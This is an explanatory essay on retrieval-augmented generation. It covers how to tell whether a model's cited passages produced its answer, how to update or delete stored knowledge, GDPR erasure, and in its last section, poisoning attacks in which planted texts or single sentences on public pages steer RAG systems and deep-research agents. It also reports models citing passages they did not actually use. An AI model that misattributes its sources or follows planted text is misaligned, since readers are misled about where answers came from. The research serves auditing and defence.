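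Planting shows that a few matching words can determine a citation, but it doesn't show that the answer came from memory. The article about Ledger was still in the prompt, so Qwen may have taken the name from it and then attached the wrong citation number. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that once the words are in the cartoon passage, a model instructed to answer only from the passages may cite it because it is following that instruction.

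Training a model to search does not seem to reduce how often it moves its citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers, regardless of what they cited. Given fixed passages, two of the agents moved their citations about as often as the original model. The third did so slightly more often on all four datasets, although the difference was statistically significant on only one.

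### Changing a date in every passage

Abbas and colleagues used counterfactual substitution to test where the answer came from. Their software picks a date or number that appears in both the answer and the retrieved passages. It skips any question that also contains the value, since the model could copy it from the question.

For a question about who plays Snowman in *Smokey and the Bandit*, the software changed 1977 to 1952 in the passages. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the film's date as 1977 and cited three of the passages, so the claim counts as coming from memory. When the software changed the iPhone's release to 1967, the model wrote that the first iPhone came out on 29 June 1967, so that claim came from the passages, even though it is absurd.

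They ran 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that need long answers, on six open models:

| Model | Parameters | Claims from memory | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 0.6 to 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 4.5 to 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 billion | 8.3% | 6.1 to 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 8.2% | 6.0 to 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.8 billion | 13.3% | 10.4 to 16.9% |
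| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 15.7% | 12.6 to 19.4% |

The rate generally rises with size among the Qwen models. The 0.5B model's rate is clearly below all the others, and the 1.5B model's is clearly below the 14B model's, but the differences among the three largest are less certain. Model family matters at least as much as size, since Llama's rate is almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. *Memory vs. Context?* reports a similar pattern across 31 models. Larger models tended to favour memory, and families differed a lot. In those tests, though, rephrasing the question changed a model's reliance on memory by up to 80 percentage points, so a rate like 8.2% describes a model with a particular prompt. Abbas and colleagues also found that the prompt affected the rate, which for Qwen2.5-7B was 5.4% with no example answers in the prompt and 12.6% with four.

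The rates also depend on how far the software moves a date. The table uses changes of 18 to 40 years. With changes of 120 to 200 years, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B doubled to 16.3%, and with changes of 2 to 5 years it fell to 4.6%. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 17.6% and 8.5%. Rejecting a date that is 150 years off may be reasonable, so the rates from the smallest changes, 4.6% and 8.5%, are probably the best estimates of how often these two models answer from memory.

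Readers can't spot claims from memory by looking for missing citations. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89 to 100% of these claims had a citation, compared with 93 to 98% of the claims from passages.

These results apply only to answers that contain a suitable date or number. About 70% of the ASQA answers did, but only about a fifth of the answers in two other datasets. In those two datasets, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory for 4 of 89 claims and 3 of 124 claims, which are too few cases to support strong conclusions.

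### The titles nobody had edited

The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates. Its software replaced the date in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage might be called "2016 Summer Olympics" while its text put the games in 2029. A model that answered "2016" may have read the title, but the software recorded the answer as coming from memory.

Abbas and colleagues discovered the error when human checkers, who could not see the original labels, disagreed with 18 of 97 of them. Dates that were still visible caused 15 of the disagreements. Correcting the error lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 18.7% to 8.2% and Llama's from 22.3% to 15.7%. The uncorrected rates had looked convincing because they were similar across models and datasets. Other substitution experiments could have the same problem if the original fact survives in a title, caption or web address.

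The largest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-14B, caused a different problem because it often flagged the edited details as possible errors. In one case the passages put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029. The model repeated that date and cited two passages, but added that the dates seemed unusually high and might be an error. It did this in 140 cases, and in 43 even with the mildest edits, where no date was impossible.

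An answer like this doesn't fit either category well, because the date came from the passage but the model also compared it with something it remembered. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages. If they had left these answers out, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B would have been 20.0% instead of 13.3%.

### What resisting an edit proves

If the model gives the same answer after the passage is edited, that shows it could answer from memory when the passage looked wrong, but it may still have used the original passage, which looked right.

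Abbas and colleagues accept this but reply that their method probably errs more often in the other direction, by labelling answers from memory as coming from the passages. Three people judged 120 answers from Qwen2.5-14B without seeing the labels. Their majority view differed from the label 20 times, and in 18 of those cases they thought the answer came from memory when the method had labelled it as coming from the passages.

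The reply does not fully answer the objection. The three people saw only edited passages and the answers to them, so they could not judge what had produced the original answer. In 15 of the 18 disputed answers, the model had followed the passage while objecting to it, so the dispute was mostly about how to classify objections. Elsewhere Abbas and colleagues describe their measure more cautiously, as resistance to contradicting evidence. That description seems right, and it is another reason to prefer the mildest edits, which a model has the least reason to resist.

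Substitution tests may be harder to use on more capable models. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a different test, in which Claude Sonnet had to report what documents claimed. With a direct prompt, it misreported about a third of the official-sounding documents that made a conflicting claim. When it reasoned before answering, only 10.3% of its reports on conflicting documents were faithful, and it often treated a document as a parody or thought experiment. If a model often doesn't take its sources at face value, a substitution test may mostly measure that tendency.

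The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested has 14 billion parameters, so nobody knows how the closed frontier models would score. They explain that their method needs the probability of each token with and without the passages, which the companies don't provide. But only their detection methods need these probabilities. A developer can label a claim by editing the passages and asking again, using any model that accepts passages in its prompt.

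### Why checking support and deleting passages fail

Asking again requires a second answer for every claim, so a signal that takes less computation would be useful. Abbas and colleagues compared ten signals, scoring each by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen memory claim as more suspicious than a randomly chosen passage claim. A perfect signal scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

The most common way to check citations is with an entailment model. If two Berlin answers are identical, but one was read from the page and the other was remembered, the entailment model receives the same page and sentence both times, so it must give the same score. A better entailment model would not help, because the input doesn't show which answer was read from the page.

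The entailment model in the main comparison averaged 0.514, and three others did little better. This result supports the argument less than it seems to, because the entailment models read edited passages that no longer contained the original date. A claim from memory therefore contradicted the passage it cited, and a careful checker should have detected that. Abbas and colleagues attribute the failure to a model answering from memory and picking a passage that agrees with its answer, but the edits had left no such passage. More likely, the checkers missed a changed number in text that otherwise matched. That is a weakness of these particular checkers, whereas the argument about Berlin applies to any checker.

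Deletion seems more promising, because it involves the generator itself. In leave-one-out attribution, an engineer removes one passage at a time and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

score of passage *i* = log *p*(answer | all passages) − log *p*(answer | all passages except *i*)

With many sources this takes many runs. *ContextCite* reduces the number by removing random sets of sentences and fitting a simple formula to the results:

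log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was in the prompt and 0 if it was not, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so the fitting method pushes most weights to zero. As a result, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The method is good at finding text that has a large effect. When an attacker had hidden instructions in a document, those instructions received the highest score more than 95% of the time. Its developers expected an answer from memory to have no high-scoring sentences.

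On the claims that Abbas and colleagues had labelled for Qwen2.5-7B, *ContextCite* scored 0.507, no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across the six models. Redundancy explains much of these low scores. If three passages give the date 1977, the model can still find it after one is deleted, and may still answer from memory after all three are deleted.

### Comparing predictions with and without the passages

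The best signals compared the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without the passages. Suppose a model gives "1977" a probability of 90% from memory and 97% with the passages. For a date it has never learned, the figures might be 5% and 97%. The final probability is the same in both cases, but the passages raised it by 7 percentage points in the first and 92 in the second. A small increase suggests that the model answered from memory.

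This comparison scored about 0.79 on average when measured at the disputed token. It scored about 0.7 over the whole sentence, because most words in a sentence have nothing to do with the date. Signals computed only with the passages present scored about 0.5 for five of the six models. A real detector would also have to find the suspicious token, which lowered the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.760 to 0.668.

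The comparison detects whether a model could recall a claim from memory, but not whether it answered from memory. Qwen2.5-7B did so for only 29 of the 220 claims it could have recalled, so a detector that flagged every recallable claim would usually be wrong. Among claims the model could recall, the score fell to 0.651.

Whether such a detector is worth using depends on the cost of its mistakes. Let a false alarm cost 1 and a missed memory claim cost *c*. If a fraction *p* of the flags are correct, the average gain from a flag is

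*c* · *p* − (1 − *p*) = *p*(1 + *c*) − 1

so flagging pays only if *p* > 1/(1 + *c*). When both mistakes are equally bad, more than half the flags have to be correct. The best result for any model was 45%, so 100 flags would prevent 45 errors and create 55.

Abbas and colleagues conclude that their detector is not accurate enough to act on. But a missed error seems worse than a false alarm, because it leaves a reader with a false idea of where an answer came from, while a false alarm only sends them to check a sound citation. If a missed error is three times as bad, only a quarter of the flags have to be correct for flagging to be worthwhile. Under that assumption, flagging would have cut the total harm from both kinds of error by about a third for Qwen2.5-14B, but would not have reduced it for the 3B and 7B models.

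### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the process that adds citations. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document stating that Kampala is the capital and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. After the answer, the model could either open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop.

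They used activation patching, which copies some of the numbers inside the network from one run into the other. If copying numbers from the relevant run makes the model cite an irrelevant document, those numbers contribute to citing. The score of a patch is

(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the model's preference for the bracket over the full stop in that run. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the citation.

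Much of the effect came from matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the network passes the result to "Uganda" in the question. The question's text was the same in both runs, but copying the network's activations at that word from one run to the other could create or remove the citation. Many components in the middle layers then contribute. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60% of the model's tendency to cite, but no component could produce much of it alone.

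The numbers at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences on the citation, though some late effects did appear there. We would expect them to matter most if citing depended on having used the document. Van Dort and Heuss could also change citations while leaving most answers unchanged. Strengthening the components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Citing and answering therefore seem to be at least partly separate processes.

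The experiment may exaggerate the role of names. The irrelevant documents were apparently about other subjects, so the name was the most obvious difference between the runs, and even a model that read carefully would have to start by noticing it. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would better test whether the model checks more than the name. The study also covers only one small model, mostly with one document at a time. Its results make post-rationalised citations easier to understand but don't identify any, because that would also require tracing how the model produced its answers.

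### When memory and passage would each be enough

The Berlin answer resembles a standard puzzle in philosophy, which *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies to neural networks. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If we test by removing one cause at a time, we will conclude that neither rock broke the bottle, because the other would still have broken it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise, they call it preemption.

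A model's memory and a passage could combine in either way. Suppose that each can add 4 to the log-odds of "Berlin", enough by itself to make the answer 98% likely. We could then delete the passage, or change it to name Bonn:

| What happens in the original run | Log-odds of "Berlin" | After deleting the passage | If the passage names Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory and passage add up | 8 | 4 | Could go either way |
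| The passage switches memory off | 4 | 4 | "Bonn" |
| The model ignores the passage | 4 | 4 | "Berlin" |
| Both act, but the total has a ceiling of 4 | 4 | 4 | Could go either way |

In the first case, the answer stays the same after deletion, but its log-odds drop from 8 to 4, which shows that the passage contributed. This is a good reason to measure log-odds, as *ContextCite* does, rather than only check whether the answer changes. Deletion can't distinguish the other three cases. If the passage stopped the model from using its memory, deleting the passage lets the model answer from memory, so the passage looks useless even though it produced the whole answer. Substitution separates that case from the one in which the model ignores the passage, provided the edit doesn't change whether the model relies on the passage or on memory.

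In the first three cases, whether the passage was used has a definite answer, even if it is hard to discover. The passage contributed all of the result, part of it or none. The ceiling case is harder because memory and passage were both active, but removing either one alone would not have changed the result. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes the view that both causes play a role in such cases. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) points out that neither was necessary for the result, so whether each counts as a cause depends on which theory of causation one adopts, and more data about the model would not settle that.

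This case may be rare. Mueller notes that effects in neural networks usually add up, and that researchers had found preemption in language models but not yet true overdetermination. There is also some evidence that a passage tends to switch memory off. In *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) asked two small models about facts the models knew, with and without a passage containing the answer. They measured the effect of the position in the network where models usually recall facts about a subject. Adding the passage made that effect about 10 times smaller in Llama-2 7B and about 35 times smaller in Phi-2.

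Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the models rely very little on memory when they have a passage. But their test disturbs memory while the answer is still in the prompt, so it has the same weakness as removing Billy's rock. The effect would be small whether the passage had switched memory off or memory was still working but the passage was enough without it.

*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) gives more direct evidence. When a text and the model's memory conflict, attention to the text suppresses the layers that would otherwise supply the remembered fact. Suppression may also occur when they agree, since even an irrelevant passage can cause it. Jeripity Venkata cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which an unrelated passage led six models to disregard a memorized answer more than 60% of the time. A model may therefore answer without recalling a fact it has memorized.

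*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that a component's role changes with the input, so an engineer can't tell whether a particular answer came from the cited source by watching a fixed memory component. Finding a signal that predicts where an answer came from isn't enough either, because a signal can record how reliable a source sounds without determining whether the answer follows it. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026), Shih, Winnicki and Cao gave models false claims in either a confident or a doubtful form, such as "The grass is definitely purple" or an unverified rumour that it is. In questions about colours, swapping one internal signal between the two forms reproduced 30 to 68% of the difference in how often three models' answers matched the claim. In questions about states and countries, a similar signal predicted almost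 perfectly which form the model had been given, but changing it in any single layer barely affected the answer.

When a model could have produced an answer from either its memory or the retrieved passage, an auditor can run two tests. Asking the question without the passage shows whether memory is enough, and asking it with a mildly altered passage shows whether the model would follow the text. Logging both results is more useful than labeling the passage "used" or "unused", because the results are still informative when that label has no clear meaning.

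## Replacing, updating and deleting knowledge in the store

Asking a question with a passage removed or altered also predicts what will happen when an operator deletes or edits that passage. The argument's fourth premise, that changing the store changes the answers, holds for many updates. It can fail if the generator learned the old fact in training, if another passage repeats it, or if the parts of the system are no longer compatible.

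### Exchanging one Wikipedia for another

Lewis and colleagues built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy. They listed 82 world leaders who had changed between those dates and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each index. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| | Leaders in 2016 | Leaders in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
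| 2016 index | 70% | 4% |
| 2018 index | 12% | 68% |

Switching to the newer index raised accuracy on the 2018 leaders from 4% to 68% without any retraining. The system still named the old leader for about ten of the 82 positions (12%). Some of those names may have come from the generator's weights, but they may also have come from the newer articles, which still mention former leaders.

This was an easy test because exchanging the whole encyclopedia updates nearly every article at once. An operator usually edits one document and may leave others that repeat the old fact. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, GPT-4 usually kept its original answer when it saw one passage supporting it and one contradicting it, but rarely when every passage contradicted it. An operator who adds a corrected page should therefore also remove the outdated one.

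The generator was also small, with 400 million parameters, and larger models tend to rely more on memory. Abbas and colleagues in effect tested updates on newer models with their date-changing experiments. Depending on the model, 1 to 16% of the claims kept the old value after every passage had changed.

### What else has to change

New contents need the least work. The software splits and embeds the new documents and leaves the other embeddings alone.

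Changing the embedding model is much harder. Each model has its own system of coordinates, so comparing a query from the new model with passages from the old one gives meaningless scores. The operator has to embed the whole store again, and Lewis and colleagues' Wikipedia store has 21 million passages. Even during training, they adjusted the part of the retriever that embeds questions but kept the part that embeds passages fixed, because changing it would have meant rebuilding the index repeatedly.

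Training the retriever's question encoder together with the generator raised accuracy on one set of questions from 41.2% to 44.0%. Part of that gain may depend on the particular pairing of encoder and generator, so it could disappear when an operator replaces either one. With BM25 as the retriever, the system scored only 31.8% on the same questions but did slightly better at fact-checking than with the neural retriever (75.1% against 74.5%). An operator therefore has to test a new retriever on each task the system performs.

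Components that write search queries can depend on both the retriever and the generator. Rewrite-Retrieve-Read, for example, trains a model to turn a question into search queries, and rewards a query only if the documents it finds let a language model answer correctly. The query writer may therefore learn wordings that suit one search engine and one generator. Other methods reward the query writer for finding relevant documents, which ties it less closely to the generator.

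Replacing the generator leaves the documents and their embeddings intact, but the same prompt can affect the new model very differently, as it did in Jeripity Venkata's tests. The new generator's weights also encode different facts. An edit that worked with the old generator may fail with the new one, so operators should repeat their update tests after changing the generator, even if the store hasn't changed.

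### Keeping risky text out of the weights

A model can't memorise a document unless the document, or something derived from it, was in its training data. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) used this principle to reduce legal risk. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain text and material under permissive software licences. They put copyrighted books, news, private emails and clinical notes only in a removable store.

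The version that worked best does not put passages in the prompt. For every token in the stored text, it saves the token and a list of numbers that the model computed from the words before it. While writing, the model computes the same kind of list for its own text so far, finds the most similar stored contexts, and sees which tokens followed them. This method is called a nearest-neighbour language model, or *k*NN-LM. The probability of the next token *y* is

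*p*(*y*) = λ · *p*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ(*y*) + (1 − λ) · *p*ₛₜₒᵣₑ(*y*)

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

In one example, the text comes from the sixth Harry Potter novel and the next word is "Azkaban", a prison. The closest stored context comes from the fourth novel, where a character talks about being sent to Azkaban. Suppose the model alone gives "Azkaban" a probability of 2%, the store gives it 80%, and λ is 0.5. The combined probability is 41%, and an engineer can look up which stored sentence raised it. If someone removes the novels and the store then gives the word a probability of zero, the combined probability falls to 1%.

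Min and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. On eight kinds of text, most of them unlike its training data, the model averaged 19.0 without a store and 12.0 with one. Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on restricted text, scored 11.3, so the store closed about 90% of the gap. Putting retrieved text in the prompt, as ordinary RAG does, closed only 27%. The stores had an advantage because each contained the same kind of text as the test.

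They also tested what happens when an author opts out. For each of the seven Harry Potter novels, they measured perplexity once with the other six in the store and once with none of them. Removing the novels raised the average from 12.9 to 16.5, close to the 17.4 of the model with no store. The novels therefore accounted for about 80% of the store's benefit, and other books in the store presumably accounted for the rest.

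Min and colleagues write that removed data is guaranteed not to contribute to any prediction. That is true of the removed copy, but after a Harry Potter novel is removed, a review that quotes it may still be in the store, and the training data may have included public discussions of Harry Potter. Min and colleagues also say that the design does not eliminate legal risk. An operator may still need permission to keep a copyrighted book in the store, and the system can copy text from it.

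### Models trained to look facts up

Another approach is to train a model on documents while trying to stop it from memorizing their facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, had GPT-4o mark the facts in 1,000 documents. A smaller model trained on these examples then marked the facts in a Wikipedia collection of about 3 billion tokens. This produced a database of 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and a value, such as Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769.

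The new model then trained on the text with database lookups written into it. Ordinary training penalizes a model for every token it fails to predict. Here the penalty left out the values:

loss = −Σ log *p*(token | earlier text), summed over all tokens except the looked-up values

The model's training input included Napoleon's birth date, but the model was not rewarded for predicting it. When it later writes about Napoleon, it generates a lookup containing the subject and relation, and the software inserts the value from the closest entry.

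*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed form of the entries with short pieces of ordinary text, each linked to a source document. Its largest store has 2.2 billion entries. The model also searches with its hidden state, the list of numbers it has computed at that point in the text, instead of a query written in words. This made answers more accurate, but people can now read only what the model found, not what it searched for.

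Both groups then switched the store off to see how much knowledge the weights still contained. The scores below are percentages, and the ordinary models were the same size and trained on the same text.

| Test | Ordinary model | Lookup model | Lookup model, store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: facts in biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues: completing factual sentences | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
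| Feldman and colleagues: trivia questions | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| Feldman and colleagues: completing factual sentences | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Feldman and colleagues: trivia, after training on web text | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |

The large drops between the last two columns mostly measure how much the store adds, although Feldman and colleagues take them as evidence that knowledge has moved from the weights to the store. A better measure of how much the training kept out of the weights is the gap between the ordinary model and the lookup model with its store off. On factual sentences, the ordinary model scored 46.3% and the lookup model 27.4%, so the training did keep a good deal out. On trivia, the scores were 7.5% and 6.0%, but a model this small would hold little trivia in its weights anyway.

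The last column may also understate what remains, because the model has lost a tool it was trained to use. On the other hand, the missing word in some of the sentences is easy to guess, as in one that says a man "is an Indian" and leaves out "actor". Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves some knowledge in the weights.

Updates should work well in these systems when the model looks up the right entry. Feldman and colleagues analyzed one set of questions and found that most errors came from retrieving the wrong entry, and that the model rarely misused a correct one. Sometimes the model did not search at all, in which case editing an entry can't change its answer. Forcing a lookup before the answer raised scores by up to 9.3 percentage points.

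Both groups tested deletion with TOFU, a benchmark with 200 fictional authors and 20 questions about each. Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting system from a model that had never trained on that data. The system also kept its other abilities, while a leading method that removes knowledge by further training made the model worse at other questions.

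The result is promising, but failing to find a difference doesn't prove that nothing remains. Facts about fictional authors are also easier to remove than facts about real people, because the model's earlier training data contained nothing about them. Facts about a real person may appear in many documents, and the software that marks facts may have missed some of them.

### A memory that nobody can read

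*MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate network to imitate the nearest-neighbour search that SILO uses. This network receives the language model's hidden state and predicts which tokens the search would have returned. After training, the system no longer needs the stored text. A nearest-neighbour store for 5 billion tokens can take up 40 terabytes, while the network that replaces it takes up 4 gigabytes.

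With this memory, the model Mistral-7B averaged 36.1% on five sets of questions, compared with 32.1% on its own and 33.4% with ordinary RAG. It also began answering 2.5 times faster with the memory than with RAG. RAG was still better on questions that require combining several documents.

An operator can switch the memory off or replace it with one trained on different documents, without changing the language model. But nobody can read what the memory contains about a person or find the source of an answer, and correcting one fact requires training it again. Other systems give a readable account of a model's knowledge that can't be used to correct it. For example, people can read the encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote for Saeed and Razniewski, but editing an article there does not change the knowledge stored in GPT-5-mini.

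MLP Memory is also replaceable only within limits. It reads the hidden states of one language model, so a different model needs its own version. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Memories*, could not include it in their tests with Llama-3.1-8B because building the training data for a new version exceeded their storage budget. They moved another kind of memory, which reads tokens instead of hidden states, from Mistral to Llama. It did not disrupt Llama, but it added no knowledge. A version of this token-reading memory trained for Llama raised accuracy on one set of questions from 17.2% to 19.5%.

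### Adding a store for corrections

Mixture-of-Memories combines two such unreadable memories with a store that people can write to. A small network called a router sets how much weight the language model and each unreadable memory get for every token. The writable store is separate, and each entry in it contains a question, its answer and a record of the source.

When a question arrives, the system scores every entry by combining similarity of meaning with similarity of wording:

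score = (1 − β) · (*q* · *k* + 1)/2 + β · (similarity of wording)

Here *q* and *k* are embeddings of the new question and the stored one, and β sets how much the wording counts. The system takes the entry with the highest score, and a second component, the gate, estimates whether its answer is correct. The gate considers how well the questions match, how far the entry is ahead of the next one, and how likely the model itself finds the answer. If the estimate is high enough, the probability of each next token becomes

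*p*(*y*) = 0.2 · *p*ₘₒ𝒹ₑₗ(*y*) + 0.8 · *p*ₛₜₒᵣₑ(*y*)

The store gives the next token of the saved answer a probability of 1. That token therefore has a final probability of at least 0.8, and every other token has at most 0.2, so a system that always picks the most likely token copies the answer exactly.

This settles the third premise for these answers. If a log shows that the gate accepted an entry, that entry produced the answer, so nobody needs to delete or alter passages to check. But the system would copy a malicious entry just as exactly.

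Lu and colleagues tested updates on Mistral and Llama. For each model, they chose 200 questions it had answered wrongly and 200 it had answered correctly, then wrote the correct answers to the first 200 into an empty store. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.5% to 100% for Llama and 99.5% for Mistral. Of the 400 answers across both models that should have stayed the same, one changed. Llama had correctly dated the film *Call Me by Your Name* to 2017, but after the update it answered "May 11, 2018", which the system had copied from an entry for another question.

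The near-perfect scores come from asking each question in exactly the words used to store it. Lu and colleagues say the test does not measure how well the system handles rephrased questions, which matter more in practice. They also tested only new entries, so we don't know what happens when an old answer and its correction are both in the store. They expect more mistakes as the store grows, because more entries could match each question.

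Training can also make a system ignore its store. Lu and colleagues put the same entries under the control of the router, which had been trained while the store was empty or nearly empty. The store then raised scores on three sets of questions by only about 1 percentage point, compared with about 8 when it stayed outside the router. The router had learned to give the store little weight because it was rarely useful during training, and continued to do so after the store was filled. Longpre and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained generators with poor retrievers. An operator who plans to fill a store later should therefore train or test the system with a full one.

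Even a readable store may not survive a change of generator:

| Design | Can people read the stored facts? | How to correct one fact | What a new generator requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | Yes | Edit the passage and embed it again | New prompts and tests |
| SILO | Yes | Edit the text and rebuild its entries | New entries, or keeping the old model to run the search |
| Zhao and colleagues' database | Yes | Edit the entry | A model trained to use lookups |
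| Co-LMLM | Yes, but not the lookups | Edit the entry | A model trained to use lookups, and a new index |
| MLP Memory | No | Train the memory again | A new memory |
| Mixture-of-Memories, writable store | Yes | Write a new entry | New embeddings and a new gate |

The difficulty in the last column can arise even without a new model. Feldman and colleagues say how to adapt their index after further training of the same model is still unsolved, because that training changes the hidden states used for searching. Ordinary RAG is less accurate in some of these comparisons, but its documents are the easiest to keep when the generator changes.

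### Deleting a document

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organization to correct or erase their personal data. Germany's federal and state data protection authorities write in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) that an operator can easily update, delete and disclose information in the store, unlike information that the language model learned in training. The German law firm Loschelder explains in its *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2026) that models hold information as statistical patterns, which makes it hard to find, change or remove.

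The authorities also point out that adding text to a prompt does not change what the model has learned, and that an unlawfully trained model remains unlawfully trained in a RAG system. In their ideal case, all the facts come from the organization's documents and the model supplies only the language. They add in a footnote that systems don't always achieve this, and that operators may need further measures because the model's own knowledge can end up in the answer.

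Experiments by Lewis and colleagues and by Abbas and colleagues support that footnote, since their systems sometimes gave answers that were in none of the retrieved passages. The generator may well have trained on the deleted document if it was public, but probably not if it was a private file, unless the organization used its own files for further training. The German guidance quotes advice from the Fraunhofer institute IESE against using such training to teach a model facts.

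Deleting a page from the store can also bring back an old error. If an operator deletes the page that names Enrique Lores as PayPal's chief executive, a model trained before March 2026 may go back to naming Alex Chriss. When the goal is to correct a page, replacing it is safer than deleting it.

Deleting a document may leave copies of its content in the store and the software around it. Suppose a customer asks a company to erase a complaint about a medical device. If passages overlap, the same sentence may appear in two of them, and the company must delete both, along with their embeddings and keyword index entries. If a language model has summarized the complaint for a monthly report, that summary is a separate document with its own passages. A cache may keep returning an answer written before the deletion. The company can find these copies reliably only if it has recorded which documents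 each summary and saved answer came from.

Audit logs make deletion harder because checking citations later requires saved answers and the text the generator received, and those records may contain the complaint too. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), a law firm's article on RAG and privacy, suggests keeping less in logs as one safeguard. A company could save only passage identifiers, but after a deletion it could no longer reconstruct what the generator had read. A reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for a short time and the identifiers for longer, although the right periods depend on how soon people are likely to dispute an answer.

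After deleting a document, an operator should ask about its contents in several different wordings, with retrieval on and with retrieval off. If the system reveals the information only when retrieval is on, a copy probably remains in the store, and the retrieval log should show where. If it reveals the information with retrieval off and the caches empty, the information is probably in the weights. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that the information is gone, because the German authorities also warn of attacks that extract training data from models, and an attacker may try far more prompts than the operator did.

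The authorities think RAG may reduce this remaining risk, because an organization that keeps its facts in a store can often use a language model that needs less training data, and such a model may contain less personal information to extract. The lookup models are an attempt to go further in that direction. However, the largest ones that the two groups trained from scratch had fewer than 400 million parameters, so nobody knows whether larger models trained the same way would keep as much out of their weights.

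## Who can write to the store

The operator is rarely the only person who can add or change text in the store. Customers write support tickets, employees upload notes, and anyone can post on the public web. The argument's fifth premise is that somebody accountable controls what the store contains. Without that control, outsiders can change the system's answers by adding or editing text, just as the operator does to correct them, because generators often follow false passages.

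### Planted documents

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested how many false texts an attacker would need. In a store of 2,681,468 genuine texts, five planted texts per question made the system give the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The size of the store gave little protection because the generator receives only a handful of passages, and the planted texts had to outrank the others on just one question.

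*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared poisoning attacks on five standard datasets and ten enlarged versions. Most worked well on the standard datasets, and simple attacks often did as well as complicated ones. Success rates fell consistently as the stores grew, perhaps because poisoned passages had to outrank more genuine ones to be retrieved.

These attacks need new texts for each question and permission to add them. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied an attack that needs neither. Deep-research systems run many web searches and write a long cited report. For 176 questions on 11 topics, 17 to 23% of the pages that three open-source systems retrieved came from sites where the public can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The systems repeatedly retrieved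 the same pages for differently worded questions.

Zhang and colleagues then simulated an attack by adding one sentence about an invented product or service to a single page per topic, without changing the live web. The searches returned the altered page in 57 to 76% of runs, and 22 to 37% of all reports named the invention. In the runs where the search returned the altered page, 38 to 51% of reports named the invention, which is the range given in the abstract. In those same runs, the share was 45 to 100% for an invented roadside-assistance company but at most 30% for an invented cryptocurrency.

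All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer products may do better. Zhang and colleagues did not attack closed products, because they would have had to plant text on the real web. But they counted the products' citations, and 12.1% of those from Gemini Deep Research went to sites where the public can post, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research. Moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements say real attempts have begun. In a simulation with 460 questions about supplements, 10% of reports named a compound that does not exist.

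### Publishers who want to be cited

Marketers use the term generative engine optimization for rewriting pages so that chatbots will cite them. Most people who do this are not attackers. An airline that rewrites its own baggage page this way, for example, may keep every fact correct. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, points out that helpful rewriting and manipulation both work by changing the text that the system reads. A filter that checks only the text will therefore struggle to tell them apart. It would also need information about whether the claims are true and whether the writer had the right to change the page.

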